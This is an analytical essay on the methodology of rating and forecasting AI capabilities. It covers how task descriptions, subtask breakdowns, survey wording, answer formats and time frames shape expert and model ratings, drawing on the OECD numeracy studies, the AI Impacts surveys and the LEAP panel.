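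Safety and manners raised similar problems. The experts worried about robots that touch people, and they considered dealing with customers or patients part of a cosmetologist's or nurse's job. A machine might curl hair correctly but alarm the customer, and it was unclear from the description whether that would count as success.

The OECD gave no guidance on what robot hardware to assume, so the experts relied on what they knew. Four of the twelve specialised in robotics, and on average they gave higher ratings than the others, perhaps because they knew of machines that the others didn't. The robotics specialists were especially confident about the physical parts of metalworking and product design. But they also tended to give slightly higher ratings on reasoning and language, where knowledge of robots should matter less, which suggests that they were more optimistic in general.

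The groups are also too small to support strong conclusions. The highest rater was a roboticist, and the lowest was in the other group. If the other ten had all averaged 50 per cent, those two alone would have put the robotics group about 8 points ahead. The roboticists also still had to guess, because they too had trouble matching unfamiliar trades to the robots they knew.

A longer description helps only if it contains the facts that determine how hard the task is. The description of the chemical waving task was thorough but didn't mention hair type, which determines how long the product has to stay on. A computer scientist might not know to ask about this, while a hairdresser might not know that it affects how hard the task is for a robot. Some of the experts suggested bringing in specialists from each trade or having a job analyst available to answer questions.

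### Later experiments with more context

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, used language models to rate the same tasks with and without added context. They argue that an O*NET task statement alone does not specify how hard the work is, which tools it involves or where it takes place, so a model has to fill in these details. Raising the temperature (a setting that makes a model's output more random) from 0 to 1 changed the rating of more than 20 per cent of the tasks without context, but less than 1.6 per cent with it. Filling in missing details may therefore make models' ratings less reliable, although the models that received context also received instructions on how to reason.

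Their larger experiment, *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), had seven models rate 18,796 combinations of task and occupation. A task scored 1 if a general-purpose AI system could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would need extra software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. Each model rated the tasks once with only basic information and once with three additions:

- news and research passages about AI
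- six facts about working conditions in the occupation
- instructions to split the task into subtasks and base the rating on whichever dominates the time.

The average score fell by a third, from 0.465 to 0.311. The number of American workers in occupations that scored above 0.5 fell from 69.0 million to 39.0 million.

Adding context to the task descriptions did not make the models' rankings better match records of what people use the chatbot Claude for. A task with recorded use had an 81.3 per cent chance of outranking a task without it when the descriptions lacked context, and a 79.7 per cent chance when they included it. Short descriptions may therefore be adequate for identifying which jobs AI affects most, but a count of affected workers based on them could be very inaccurate.

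This is closer to the experiment that the OECD lacked, since the tasks were the same in both conditions, and the result fits the idea that short descriptions hide how difficult tasks are. But Mouchel and colleagues added the passages, the working conditions and the instructions all at once, so it's unclear which of them lowered the scores. An instruction to look for the slowest part of a task could lower the scores even if the model learned nothing new about the work. The experiment also doesn't show that the lower ratings are more accurate. In the earlier paper, human and automatic judges preferred the ratings made with context in over 72 per cent of disagreements. The researchers made similar comparisons for the later paper, but they don't count them as evidence because they had hand-picked the items.

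The choice of task list can matter as much as the context. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, had eight language models estimate how much of each task current AI could perform. They compared tasks from UK Civil Service job adverts with the standard lists in O*NET and in ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations:

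| Occupation | Job adverts | O*NET | ISCO-08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Lawyers | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| HR managers | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

Economists look much more exposed on the standard lists, which have 12 or 13 tasks each, than in 2,818 real job adverts. The other two occupations show no consistent pattern. The lists also differ in content, and economists in government may do different work from those elsewhere, so, as with the manicure and chemical waving, the difference in ratings may not be due to the description alone.

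Agreement between raters is weak evidence that short task descriptions don't distort ratings. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) acknowledges that people may interpret short O*NET statements differently, but infers from strong agreement between human and language model ratings that this had little effect on the main results. Yet people and models could agree because they fill in missing details from the same stereotype of the job. For example, they might all picture an economist writing reports at a desk and overlook the meetings.

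Some researchers keep the amount of detail constant instead. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about which tasks people would hand over to AI, gives all 45 of its task descriptions a similar length, tone and level of detail. This keeps differences in length from distorting comparisons within the survey. The descriptions may still not be equally complete, because the same number of words may cover everything that matters about booking a restaurant but very little of what matters about caring for a patient.

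Missing context can also make a task harder for the AI system. *GDPval* (2025), a direct test of AI models on professional work, included a trial with prompts cut to 42 per cent of their original length on average. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened prompts because it struggled to work out the missing context. Shortening a task's description might therefore raise its rating, even though the system performs worse when its instructions are short. Raters need to know whether the system will receive only the written description or everything that a worker in that job would know.

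### Why the parts do not add up to the whole

The July survey also listed the subtasks a person would go through and asked which ones AI could do independently. In cosmetology, most experts thought AI could select the right materials and keep the workstation clean. They were less sure about manicure techniques, and few thought it could place rods correctly in someone's hair. Many said the breakdown made the tasks easier to think about.

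A machine can be good at every step and still often fail at the whole task. If a task has ten steps, the machine succeeds at each one 95 per cent of the time and failures are independent, its chance of completing all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

An AI system would need to succeed at each of ten independent steps about 99.5 per cent of the time to complete the whole task 95 per cent of the time. So a rater could be nearly certain that the system can do each step and still have good reason to doubt that it can do the whole task.

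Failures are often not independent. If the machine fails on the same awkward cases at every step, it could complete the whole task up to 95 per cent of the time, but only 50 per cent if failures never coincide. The July experts were more worried that errors would build up, since a small mistake in gripping a part can spoil every movement that follows. Similarly, in software, *ProgramDistill* (2026) reports that AI coding agents succeed less often as a task requires more repairs that depend on one another, and that longer inputs alone don't explain the decline.

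Majority votes can produce the same mismatch even when each expert is consistent. Suppose three experts rate a task with three subtasks, and each thinks that AI would fail at a different one. Each subtask gets two yes votes out of three, so the panel finds that AI can do every part, but all three experts say that it can't do the whole task.

A whole task can also be easier for a machine than its parts suggest, because the machine may not need every step a person takes. In one of the exam tasks, an office assistant has to find files in several folders before analysing the complaints. A program with direct access to the data can skip the search, and the July instructions let raters assume that kind of access. Some experts therefore doubted that a job analysis written for people was the right way to break down a task for a machine.

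A task's rating also depends on how researchers combine the ratings of its subtasks. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, split each O*NET task into three to six subtasks, have language models rate them, and average the ratings, weighted by how long each subtask takes. One of their examples is preparing a tax return, which involves gathering documents, calculating taxable income, talking to the client and authorising the return for submission. Suppose AI can do everything except authorise the return, and authorising it takes 5 per cent of the time. The task's average rating would then be 95 per cent, although AI could not finish a return without a person.

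Mouchel and colleagues rate a task by the subtask that takes most of the time. If talking to the client took 60 per cent of the time and AI could not speed it up, the tax return would score 0 under their rule, whereas a time-weighted average could still give it 40 per cent. Either rule may suit an economist who wants to know how much work AI could save, but neither gives the probability that AI completes the task.

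The order of the steps matters too. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes a model by Demirer and colleagues in which AI takes over runs of adjacent steps and firms regroup the remaining steps into new jobs. Two jobs with the same average rating could then face different risks, depending on whether the steps AI can do are adjacent.

### Rating capabilities instead of tasks

In September 2022 the OECD tried asking experts about the capabilities behind each task. It dropped four of the 13 tasks because they were written questions or had limited descriptions. This removed some of the tasks that could have shown whether a fuller description lowers a rating. For the remaining nine, it gave the experts videos and a revised job analysis.

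The OECD took 18 capabilities, including language understanding, sensory perception, dexterity and navigation, from a 2017 McKinsey Global Institute report on automation, and selected a few for each task. The experts rated AI's current level in each capability and the level a person would need for the task. Level 1 was basic and level 3 was human-like. For dexterity, level 1 meant handling simple objects, level 2 handling delicate ones such as an egg, and level 3 "high human dexterity and coordination".

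For each task, the OECD then calculated the share of capabilities in which AI matched or exceeded the level that people need. Suppose a rater gives these answers for a hairdressing task:

| Capability | AI's level | Level needed |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 2 | 2 |
| Recognising patterns | 3 | 2 |
| Sensory perception | 2 | 3 |
| Dexterity | 1 | 3 |

AI scores 50 per cent, although it cannot wrap hair around a rod. Kalamova acknowledges that the method treats all capabilities as equally important. A more recent study, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), lets people choose five capabilities for each work activity and divide 100 points among them. Weights help, but a machine without dexterity could still score 40 on a task that requires it, even if dexterity got 60 of the points.

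The September scores resembled July's for some tasks, such as nursing, which looked difficult in both studies, but differed for others. The differences don't show that either set of ratings was wrong, because July's percentages measured confidence that AI could do the task and September's measured a share of capabilities. The OECD also changed the materials and the question at the same time, so the differences are weak evidence about the effect of better descriptions.

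The experts found the new questions hard to answer. They thought the capabilities were vaguely defined and overlapped. The example for basic language generation was "web crawl results", which has more to do with finding information than with writing. The scale gave object detection, light and temperature as examples of basic social and emotional sensing, the same examples it gave for basic sensory perception.

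The experts also could not tell what "human-like" meant in the levels, or how accurate a system had to be to move up a level, and they wanted at least five levels instead of three. An experiment by Ledingham and colleagues suggests that clear anchors may matter more than the number of levels, at least when a language model is the rater. When they repeated their original prompt, 94.6 per cent of scores were within 0.1 of the first run. The figure was 92.3 per cent when they reduced the scale to three bands, and 85.6 per cent when they removed the numbers that marked the bands.

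The task descriptions still had many of the gaps that raters had filled in July. The experts did not know whether to imagine a humanoid robot or a specialised device, or whether it would work alone or assist a person. Some were unsure whether to rate AI's dexterity in general or in this particular task. Many answered "Don't know" when asked about AI's level.

The question about people added a new source of variation. Some experts said they expected more of a person than of a machine in tasks that involved social contact, because customers make allowances for a machine. A rater who sets a higher standard for human nurses therefore gives AI a lower score, even if their opinion of AI is the same.

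The OECD concluded that complex work tasks are difficult to rate because raters must judge every capability involved and how those capabilities combine. It decided to look for other uses for the exam tasks and to explore O*NET's scales, which attach a concrete example to each level. On the OECD's later AI exposure measure, AI matches job requirements most closely in office and administrative support, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*.

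## How does the wording of a survey question change the answer?

Adding detail to a task description gives raters new information, so their ratings may reasonably change. But two questions that ask for the same thing in different words should get the same answer. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It asked some when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every job. The dates given for jobs were more than sixty years later than those for tasks.

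### Every task or every job

AI Impacts chose at random which question each researcher saw. Its questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) contains these definitions:

- "High-level machine intelligence" exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- An occupation is "fully automatable" once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" means that this holds for all occupations: "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task", and do so "better and more cheaply than human workers".

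Both groups saw instructions to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption."

Each respondent gave three points on a timeline, for example the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves and read off the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the results for all three surveys:

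| Survey | Every task | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2023 dates come from 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random and the gap appeared in every survey, so it is very unlikely that one group happened to contain more optimists.

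If jobs consist of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every job. So for any given year:

P(machines can do every job) ≥ P(machines can do every task)

The date for jobs should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the two questions as "logically similar". The definition of full automation refers to a whole occupation as "the task". It also requires only that machines "could be built", which is easier to satisfy than requiring that they exist.

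Each respondent saw only one of the questions, so none contradicted themselves. But the two questions produced incompatible forecasts, and either could be quoted as "what AI researchers expect".

The exact size of the gap is uncertain. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, the last of which was 50 years ahead for occupations and 40 years ahead for tasks. The forecast of 2116 was 93 years ahead, so it depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting and averaging the curves involve judgement. The direction of the gap is more certain because it also appears at closer dates: the 2023 forecast reached a 10 per cent chance in 2027 for tasks and in 2037 for occupations.

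### Why were the dates for jobs so late?

Grace and her co-authors say they don't know why questions about occupations and tasks get different answers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues suggest in the paper's 2024 preprint that respondents may have included physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks. A definition limited to mental work can produce early dates. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters gave a median of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task, although they were different people answering later.

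The 2016 forecasts for individual jobs count against this explanation. The paper on that survey breaks them down by where respondents took their undergraduate degrees:

| Years from 2016 to a 50% chance | Asia | North America |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 30 | 74 |
| Truck driver | 10 | 11 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 41 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 124 |
| All occupations | 104 | 169 |

Neither group put surgery, which takes great dexterity, much later than "every task", but both put AI research, which is mostly done at a computer, at least fifty years later. (Respondents from Asia even put AI research after the automation of all occupations, which include AI research, though the five-year difference may come from the curve fitting.) In 2023 AI Impacts also asked for an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91 mentions),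 followed by the sciences (77). Researchers were evidently not thinking mainly of manual work, though they may overrate the difficulty of their own.

Only the group asked about tasks also had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the group asked about occupations could have allowed for wars or other disasters. The forecast for tasks rose from 10 per cent in 2027 to 50 per cent in 2047, so it was probably around 30 per cent for 2037, when the forecast for occupations reached 10 per cent. For disruption alone to explain that gap, respondents would have to expect a two-in-three chance that it would block the technology within 14 years. The questionnaire's list of narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, doesn't mention disruption either, yet in 2023 respondents expected even the hardest of those tasks to be feasible within 27 years.

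Respondents may have been thinking about when employers would replace people, although AI Impacts had told them not to. The wording may have contributed to this. In one version, respondents estimate how likely it is that full automation "will happen" by a given date, while in the matching question about tasks they estimate how likely it is that high-level machine intelligence "exists". "Full automation of labor" also sounds like a description of an economy. But the instruction to consider feasibility appears twice in the section on jobs, and respondents who were thinking about adoption are unlikely to have expected truck driving to be fully automated in about ten years. Slow adoption also doesn't explain well why they gave such a late date for automating the job of AI researcher, since AI researchers' employers could start using new software almost at once.

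The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. The group asked about jobs began by giving dates for four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Next, they named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable and gave a date for it. Only then did they answer the question about all occupations. Someone who has just said that the hardest job will take 90 years can't consistently say that all jobs will take 45. The group asked about tasks answered the general question without first having to think of a hard case.

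Some commentators have suggested that the narrower tasks made "every task" look easy. In the 2022 questionnaire, however, those tasks come in part five of seven, long after the question about every task in part one, and the gap was wider that year than in either of the other surveys. (AI Impacts made some changes to the order in 2023.)

Respondents may also think of a task as something small and well defined. A job includes deciding what needs doing, which few people would list as a task. But asking about jobs doesn't always produce dates in the next century. In an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom, high-level machine intelligence only had to match a typical human in most professions, so respondents could leave out the hardest jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that they gave it roughly a 50 per cent chance of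 arriving by the middle of this century.

The best explanation is probably that people asked about "every task" don't go through the tasks and look for the hardest. The late date for AI researchers fits this, because respondents gave it before they had to name one of the last jobs to be automated. It also fits that in 2023 respondents put "every task" 24 years away but one of the narrower tasks, solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, 27 years away. That comparison is imperfect, since human workers had not solved those problems either.

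AI Impacts could test this explanation by having half of the people who are asked about tasks rate the same four jobs and name a hard one before they answer. If their date for "every task" moved into the next century, thinking of hard cases would be the main cause of the gap. If it did not move, the words "task" and "occupation" would matter more. Another approach is to specify the tasks, as Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) did in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They asked about more than 90 per cent of the tasks in O*NET, so a few very hard tasks could not determine the answer.

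AI Impacts also asked researchers how far their own area had progressed towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending that rate gives a median of 19 years from 2023, close to the 24 years for "every task" and far from the 93 years for all occupations. The 24-year estimate could still be too short, because a researcher's own area may not be the hardest one.

Readers often see only the earlier date, which is the one for tasks. The 2026 review describes how expert opinion moved from 2061 to 2047, and both dates are for tasks. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), AI Impacts gives the date for tasks as its main result and admits to "biasedly not including" the answers about full automation.

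### A share of votes is not a probability

A result can also mislead if researchers report it as the answer to a question they didn't ask. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Forecasting Research Institute, November 2025) reports on the institute's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI could write prize-winning novels and finish years of research in weeks.

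The institute asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the progress made by then. The average prediction for the rapid scenario was 23 per cent, which the institute reported as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress.

Critics objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. The blogger titotal explains why in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose one expert is certain that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 51 per cent of the panel will vote for "rapid". Another sees a 51 per cent chance of progress so fast that everybody will vote for "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to. Each expects an average vote share of 51 per cent for "rapid", but they have very different views of the future.

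The relation between the two quantities is:

expected share of votes = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the probability that rapid progress is the best match, a is the share of the panel that would recognise it, and b is the share that would vote for it even if it were not the best match. If a is 60 per cent and b is 20 per cent, an expected share of 23 per cent implies that p is 7.5 per cent. If a is 70 per cent and b is zero, the same share implies that p is 33 per cent. The institute didn't ask for a or b, so nobody can work out p from the answers.

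Critics also complained that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress and that there was no option for less. One of the report's authors, speaking personally, replied that the words "best matching" covered progress slower or faster than the three scenarios described. The author also said that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The author defended asking about votes because no objective test could settle which scenario had come true. The panel could settle it with a later vote, and the institute could then reward accurate predictions.

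The institute later corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), to state that the average expert expects 23 per cent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. This describes the answers accurately but is less useful to somebody who wants to know how likely rapid progress is.

### Percentages, odds and yes or no

The answer format can matter even more than the wording of the question. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5 per cent. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of rare events such as being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues cite a similarly large difference for risks from AI, and suggest that AI researchers may be less easily swayed by the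 format because they are used to working with numbers.

The institute changed both the form of the answer and the examples, so the result doesn't show how much either contributed. The effect is likely to be largest for very small probabilities. Someone who thinks an event is extremely unlikely may write 1 per cent because it is the smallest whole number above zero, while the "1 in X" form lets them give a smaller probability. This limit doesn't affect a rater who thinks AI can probably do a task.

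Rewording a question sometimes makes little difference. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports median answers of 5, 10 and 5 per cent to three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or a similar loss of power. The answers were still slightly inconsistent, because the version with the 10 per cent median covered only extinction caused by human inability to control AI, which can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in general.

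Comparisons between separate surveys are much weaker evidence about wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. The survey adapted one of these questions and offered ranges as answers, and the median answer was 40 to 60 per cent. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about the subject, the wording was slightly different, and more than two years had passed since the earlier survey, so the ranges may have had little effect on the median.

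Raters usually judge an AI system's capability by giving either a percentage or an answer of "yes", "no" or "maybe". A yes-or-no answer is easy to give and to count, but it hides how sure the rater is. If all raters say yes when they are more than 50 per cent sure, those who are 51 and 99 per cent sure give the same answer, while those who are 49 and 51 per cent sure give opposite answers. Undecided raters can answer "maybe", but some raters will use it only when they have no idea, and others whenever they have any doubt.

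A percentage preserves these differences if raters understand what it measures and researchers keep the detail. The OECD collected percentages in its study of adult skills and then turned most of them into yes or no votes, so its main results lost much of the detail. Percentages can also look more precise than the judgement behind them. In 2023 AI Impacts asked how much less progress AI would have made with half as much funding, computing or other input. So many people answered 0 or 100 per cent that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the question.

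### What does "50%" mean?

Suppose a rater answers "50%" when asked whether AI can process a company's travel reimbursement forms. The rater might be unsure whether AI can do the task at all, or might think it has a 50% chance of getting any given form right. The rater might also think that it gets every typed form right and every handwritten one wrong, and that half the forms are typed.

All three beliefs predict that AI has a 50 per cent chance of getting one randomly chosen form right. They make different predictions about two attempts:

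| What the rater means by "50%" | Both right on the same form, tried twice | Both right on two different forms |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure whether AI can do the task | 50% | 50% |
| AI succeeds half the time on every form | 25% | 25% |
| AI can handle half of the forms | 50% | 25% |

If the rater is unsure, the company can find out by testing the AI on a few forms. If the AI succeeds half the time, at random, somebody has to check every total. If it can handle only typed forms, the company can give it those and leave the rest to staff.

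The 2022 questionnaire from AI Impacts uses 50 per cent as a probability, a success rate and a share of tasks. Respondents were asked when there would be an "even chance (50%)" that AI could do each task. One task was to beat the best players of the computer game Starcraft 2 "at least 50% of the time", and another was to outperform novices on "50% of Atari games". A respondent could therefore be 50 per cent sure that AI would win 50 per cent of the time. The questions avoid confusion by stating the required success rate and asking separately for the probability of reaching it. A question such as "How well can AI do this, from 0 to 100%?" leaves it unclear which meaning is intended.

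Percentages can also describe amounts of work. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 5 per cent of US workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030. The 5 per cent is a share of people and the 80 per cent is a share of work, so neither is the probability that AI will be able to do somebody's job. More than half of staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published the survey, expected AI to be able to do that much of their own work.

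Even AI researchers sometimes misread percentages. In 2023 AI Impacts discarded 555 of 17,793 answers because the probability that AI would have reached a milestone fell over time, which is impossible. It discarded another 117 because the three percentages added up to 100 and the same person had given falling probabilities in another answer. Those respondents had probably divided 100 per cent between the three dates.

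This mistake is often impossible to spot. Suppose someone gives chances of 20, 30 and 50 per cent for the next 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts would take this to mean that AI has an even chance of reaching the milestone within 50 years. But if the respondent was dividing 100 per cent among the three periods, they meant an even chance within 20 years and certainty within 50.

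## How does the time frame change the answer?

Four specialists in mathematical reasoning gave the OECD similar opinions in September 2022. They said AI was close to passing PIAAC's numeracy test and would probably pass it within a year. Their ratings still differed widely, because they were not all rating AI as of the same date.

A rater who hears the question "Can AI do this task?" might be judging:

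- what existing systems can do today
- what a team could build from today's techniques within the preparation allowance
- what will exist by some later date.

The OECD asked raters what a team could build within a year. A "yes" in December 2021 could therefore be correct even if no system passed the test until December 2022. Only published techniques counted, so the year allowed for engineering, not new discoveries. This distinction is hard to maintain in a fast-moving field, because a rater who imagines one team working for a year may also imagine what everyone else will have done by then.

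Forecasting surveys can combine a future date with an allowance of time for development. AI Impacts calls a task "feasible" if a leading lab with ample resources could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to try. A task could be feasible in 2030 and still undone in 2035 if no lab tried. In the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues instead asked when somebody would achieve each milestone and make it public, which is easier to check.

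### The 2022 numeracy ratings

The OECD repeated the numeracy exercise because the original eleven raters had disagreed so much. Some of them helped to revise the instructions at a second workshop, and the new version made several changes:

- Raters received a description of the skills and question formats in the test, with nine sample questions of varying difficulty.
- They had to outline one system that could take the whole test, and then rate that system on each question.
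- The assumed budget rose from USD 1 million to that of a major commercial AI project.
- They could assume that somebody had converted the questions into a format suited to a machine, so that having to click on an answer no longer counted against AI.

The OECD reports that the four specialists found the instructions clear and did not think the variety of questions made it hard to judge a single system. They talked mainly about how fast their field was moving. Google had recently introduced Minerva, a language model with extra training on quantitative problems, and leading labs were working on models that could read both images and text.

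One specialist nevertheless rated AI very low, and two gave middling ratings. The OECD's accounts conflict about the fourth, whose ratings were mostly positive according to its main report on the study and mostly negative according to Staneva. The discussion showed how little they disagreed about AI itself:

| Time frame | Could AI pass the numeracy test? |
|---|---|
| Existing systems in September 2022 | Not yet, but close |
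| After a year's work | Probably |
| In five years | Yes |

The specialist with the lowest ratings had judged existing systems, while the other three had allowed for what a year's work would achieve. Suppose all four thought there was a 10 per cent chance that an existing system could answer a question and an 80 per cent chance after a year's work. If one answered 10 and the other three answered 80, their ratings would have a standard deviation of 35 points, as large as the spread among the original eleven, even though all four agreed on both probabilities.

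Allowing an extra year has this effect only when the year would change a rater's answer. The OECD also used the revised instructions in its study of school science questions, and the experts' averages were much closer together. Those questions are mostly text, which AI already handled fairly well in 2022, so whether a rater counted the extra year probably mattered less. The time frame also doesn't fully explain the numeracy ratings, since the three specialists who counted the year still disagreed with each other.

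The OECD concluded that future instructions should use shorter time frames. This would narrow the gap between what exists and what a team could build, but raters would still have to take into account the development time they are allowed, which the most sceptical specialist had not done. Asking each rater for one answer about existing systems and another about what a team could build with a year's work would have shown the difference directly.

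None of the OECD's studies varied only the allowance, so its effect on the ratings is unknown. The larger budget also makes the study harder to repeat. If major commercial projects grow more expensive, the imaginary team will have more money, and ratings could rise even if the techniques stay the same. A fixed sum isn't fully stable either, because a million dollars buys more computing each year.

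### Did clearer instructions reduce the disagreement?

Staneva compares how far apart the experts' average ratings were in each numeracy study:

| | 2016 | December 2021 | September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of averages | 22.3 | 35.1 | 24.0 |
| Raters | 11 | 11 | 4 |
| Expertise | Mixed | Mixed | Mathematical reasoning |
| Assumed budget | USD 1 million | USD 1 million | Major commercial project |
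| How they rated | During a two-day meeting | Online, before meeting | Online, before meeting |

The drop from 35.1 to 24.0 may not be due to the new instructions, because specialists might have agreed more closely under the old ones too. They also rated AI nine months later, when more results were available. Those results could have brought raters together, or they could have pushed them apart by making the extra year matter more, in which case the instructions improved agreement by more than the measured drop. To isolate the effect of the instructions, the OECD would have had to give the old and new versions to randomly chosen halves of one group at the same time.

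With only four raters, the drop could also be due to chance. If experts' averages follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 24.0 from four people is compatible with a true value anywhere from 14 points to the largest spread the scale allows. Even the rise from 22.3 to 35.1 between 2016 and 2021 is not statistically significant by the usual threshold. The raters in 2016 could also discuss the questions while rating them, which may have kept their answers closer together.

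The OECD notes that the specialists' majority ratings resembled those of the original eleven. They were 12 percentage points lower on Level 2 questions and somewhat higher on the rest. The OECD infers that neither the new instructions nor the change in expertise had much effect on group ratings. But a bigger budget and nine months of progress should have raised the ratings, while having to imagine one system for the whole test should have lowered them. The similar ratings may mean that these effects were small or cancelled out.

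### Could the numeracy ratings reflect real change in AI?

By majority vote, AI's numeracy score fell by 14 points between 2016 and 2021. A real decline is almost impossible, because published techniques remain available. Whatever a team could have built for a million dollars in 2016, it could also have built in 2021 for the same amount, adjusted for inflation.

The fall seems to come from the raters, not from changes in the OECD's method. Some raters were new, and others, like Vasile Rus, had a more general system in mind than before. The changes in method should, if anything, have raised the later score. In 2016 raters could answer only yes, maybe or no, and some used "maybe" for a hesitant yes, which the majority vote left out. In 2021 a hesitant rater could answer 75%, which counted as a yes. The 2021 score also includes the specialists' ratings from September 2022, after AI had improved.

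There could have been a real improvement despite the fall, but the ratings are too noisy to show it. For the six people who took part in both studies, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average change runs from a fall of 36 points to a rise of 52. Without Rus, the interval still just includes zero. The numeracy ratings are therefore about as consistent with no progress as with a great deal of it.

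In literacy, by contrast, the majority score rose from 55 to 80 per cent between the two studies, and from 48 to 85 per cent among the six repeat raters. The OECD calls the increase in experts' average ratings significant, but its p-values of 0.08 for the full groups and 0.05 for the repeat raters come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a rise. Two-sided tests would give about 0.15 and 0.10. Developments outside the survey are a better reason to believe in the change. Researchers introduced large pre-trained language models from 2018 and scores on reading benchmarks climbed, while numeracy had no comparable breakthrough before 2021.

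### Asking for a date or for a probability

Researchers who ask about the future can fix the year or fix the probability. A fixed-year question is "How likely is this by 2040?" and a fixed-probability question is "By what year is this 50 per cent likely?" Both are about the same curve:

F(t) = the probability that AI can do the task by year t

In a fixed-year question, respondents estimate the probability that AI will be able to do a task by a given year. In a fixed-probability question, they estimate the year by which that probability will reach a given level. Someone who gives a probability of 50 per cent for 2040 should therefore also give 2040 as the year when the probability reaches 50 per cent.

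People give different forecasts when asked when an event will reach a given probability than when asked how likely it is by a given date. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) quotes an example from the first AI Impacts survey. Some respondents were asked when there would be a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and their median answer was 40 years. Others were asked how likely this was within 40 years, and their median answer was 30 per cent. For AI writing a top-forty hit, the median date for a 50 per cent chance was 10 years away, but the median probability within 10 years was 27.5 per cent.

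Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023. A 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task was 17 years away in the fixed-probability answers and 34 years away in the fixed-year answers. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Zhang and colleagues report that the fixed-probability form made forecasts 57 per cent shorter in 2019. They seem to have taken this figure directly from a coefficient of −0.57 in a model of the logarithm of time. Since e^−0.57 is about 0.57, the forecasts were 57 per cent as long, or 43 per cent shorter. They also warn that the result would not remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of factors they tested, though it agrees with the AI Impacts surveys.

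The effect is less consistent for narrow tasks. Levermore compared the two forms for ten of these tasks, and the fixed-year form gave a later forecast for five, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two.

Nobody has established why the answers differ. One possible reason is that the fixed-probability form makes respondents name the year by which they see a 90 per cent chance that AI will be able to do the task. Any year given by somebody who sees a 30 per cent chance that AI will never do the task will overstate their confidence. In the fixed-year form, they can keep their answer at or below 70 per cent for every year.

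We also don't know which form of the question gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weight the two equally. That is a reasonable compromise, but the average of two forecasts isn't necessarily better than either, and both could be too late. To compare them fairly, researchers need many tasks whose outcomes are known. The fixed-year questions about tasks in 2016 asked about dates at least ten years ahead, so in 2023 Levermore could score only the fixed-probability answers. The ten years ended in mid-2026, so a researcher could now score both kinds of answers.

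A similar mismatch appears in a more recent panel. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of expert human work, for AI to complete it 80 per cent of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts, made when the figure stood at 1.5 hours. (Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting contests.)

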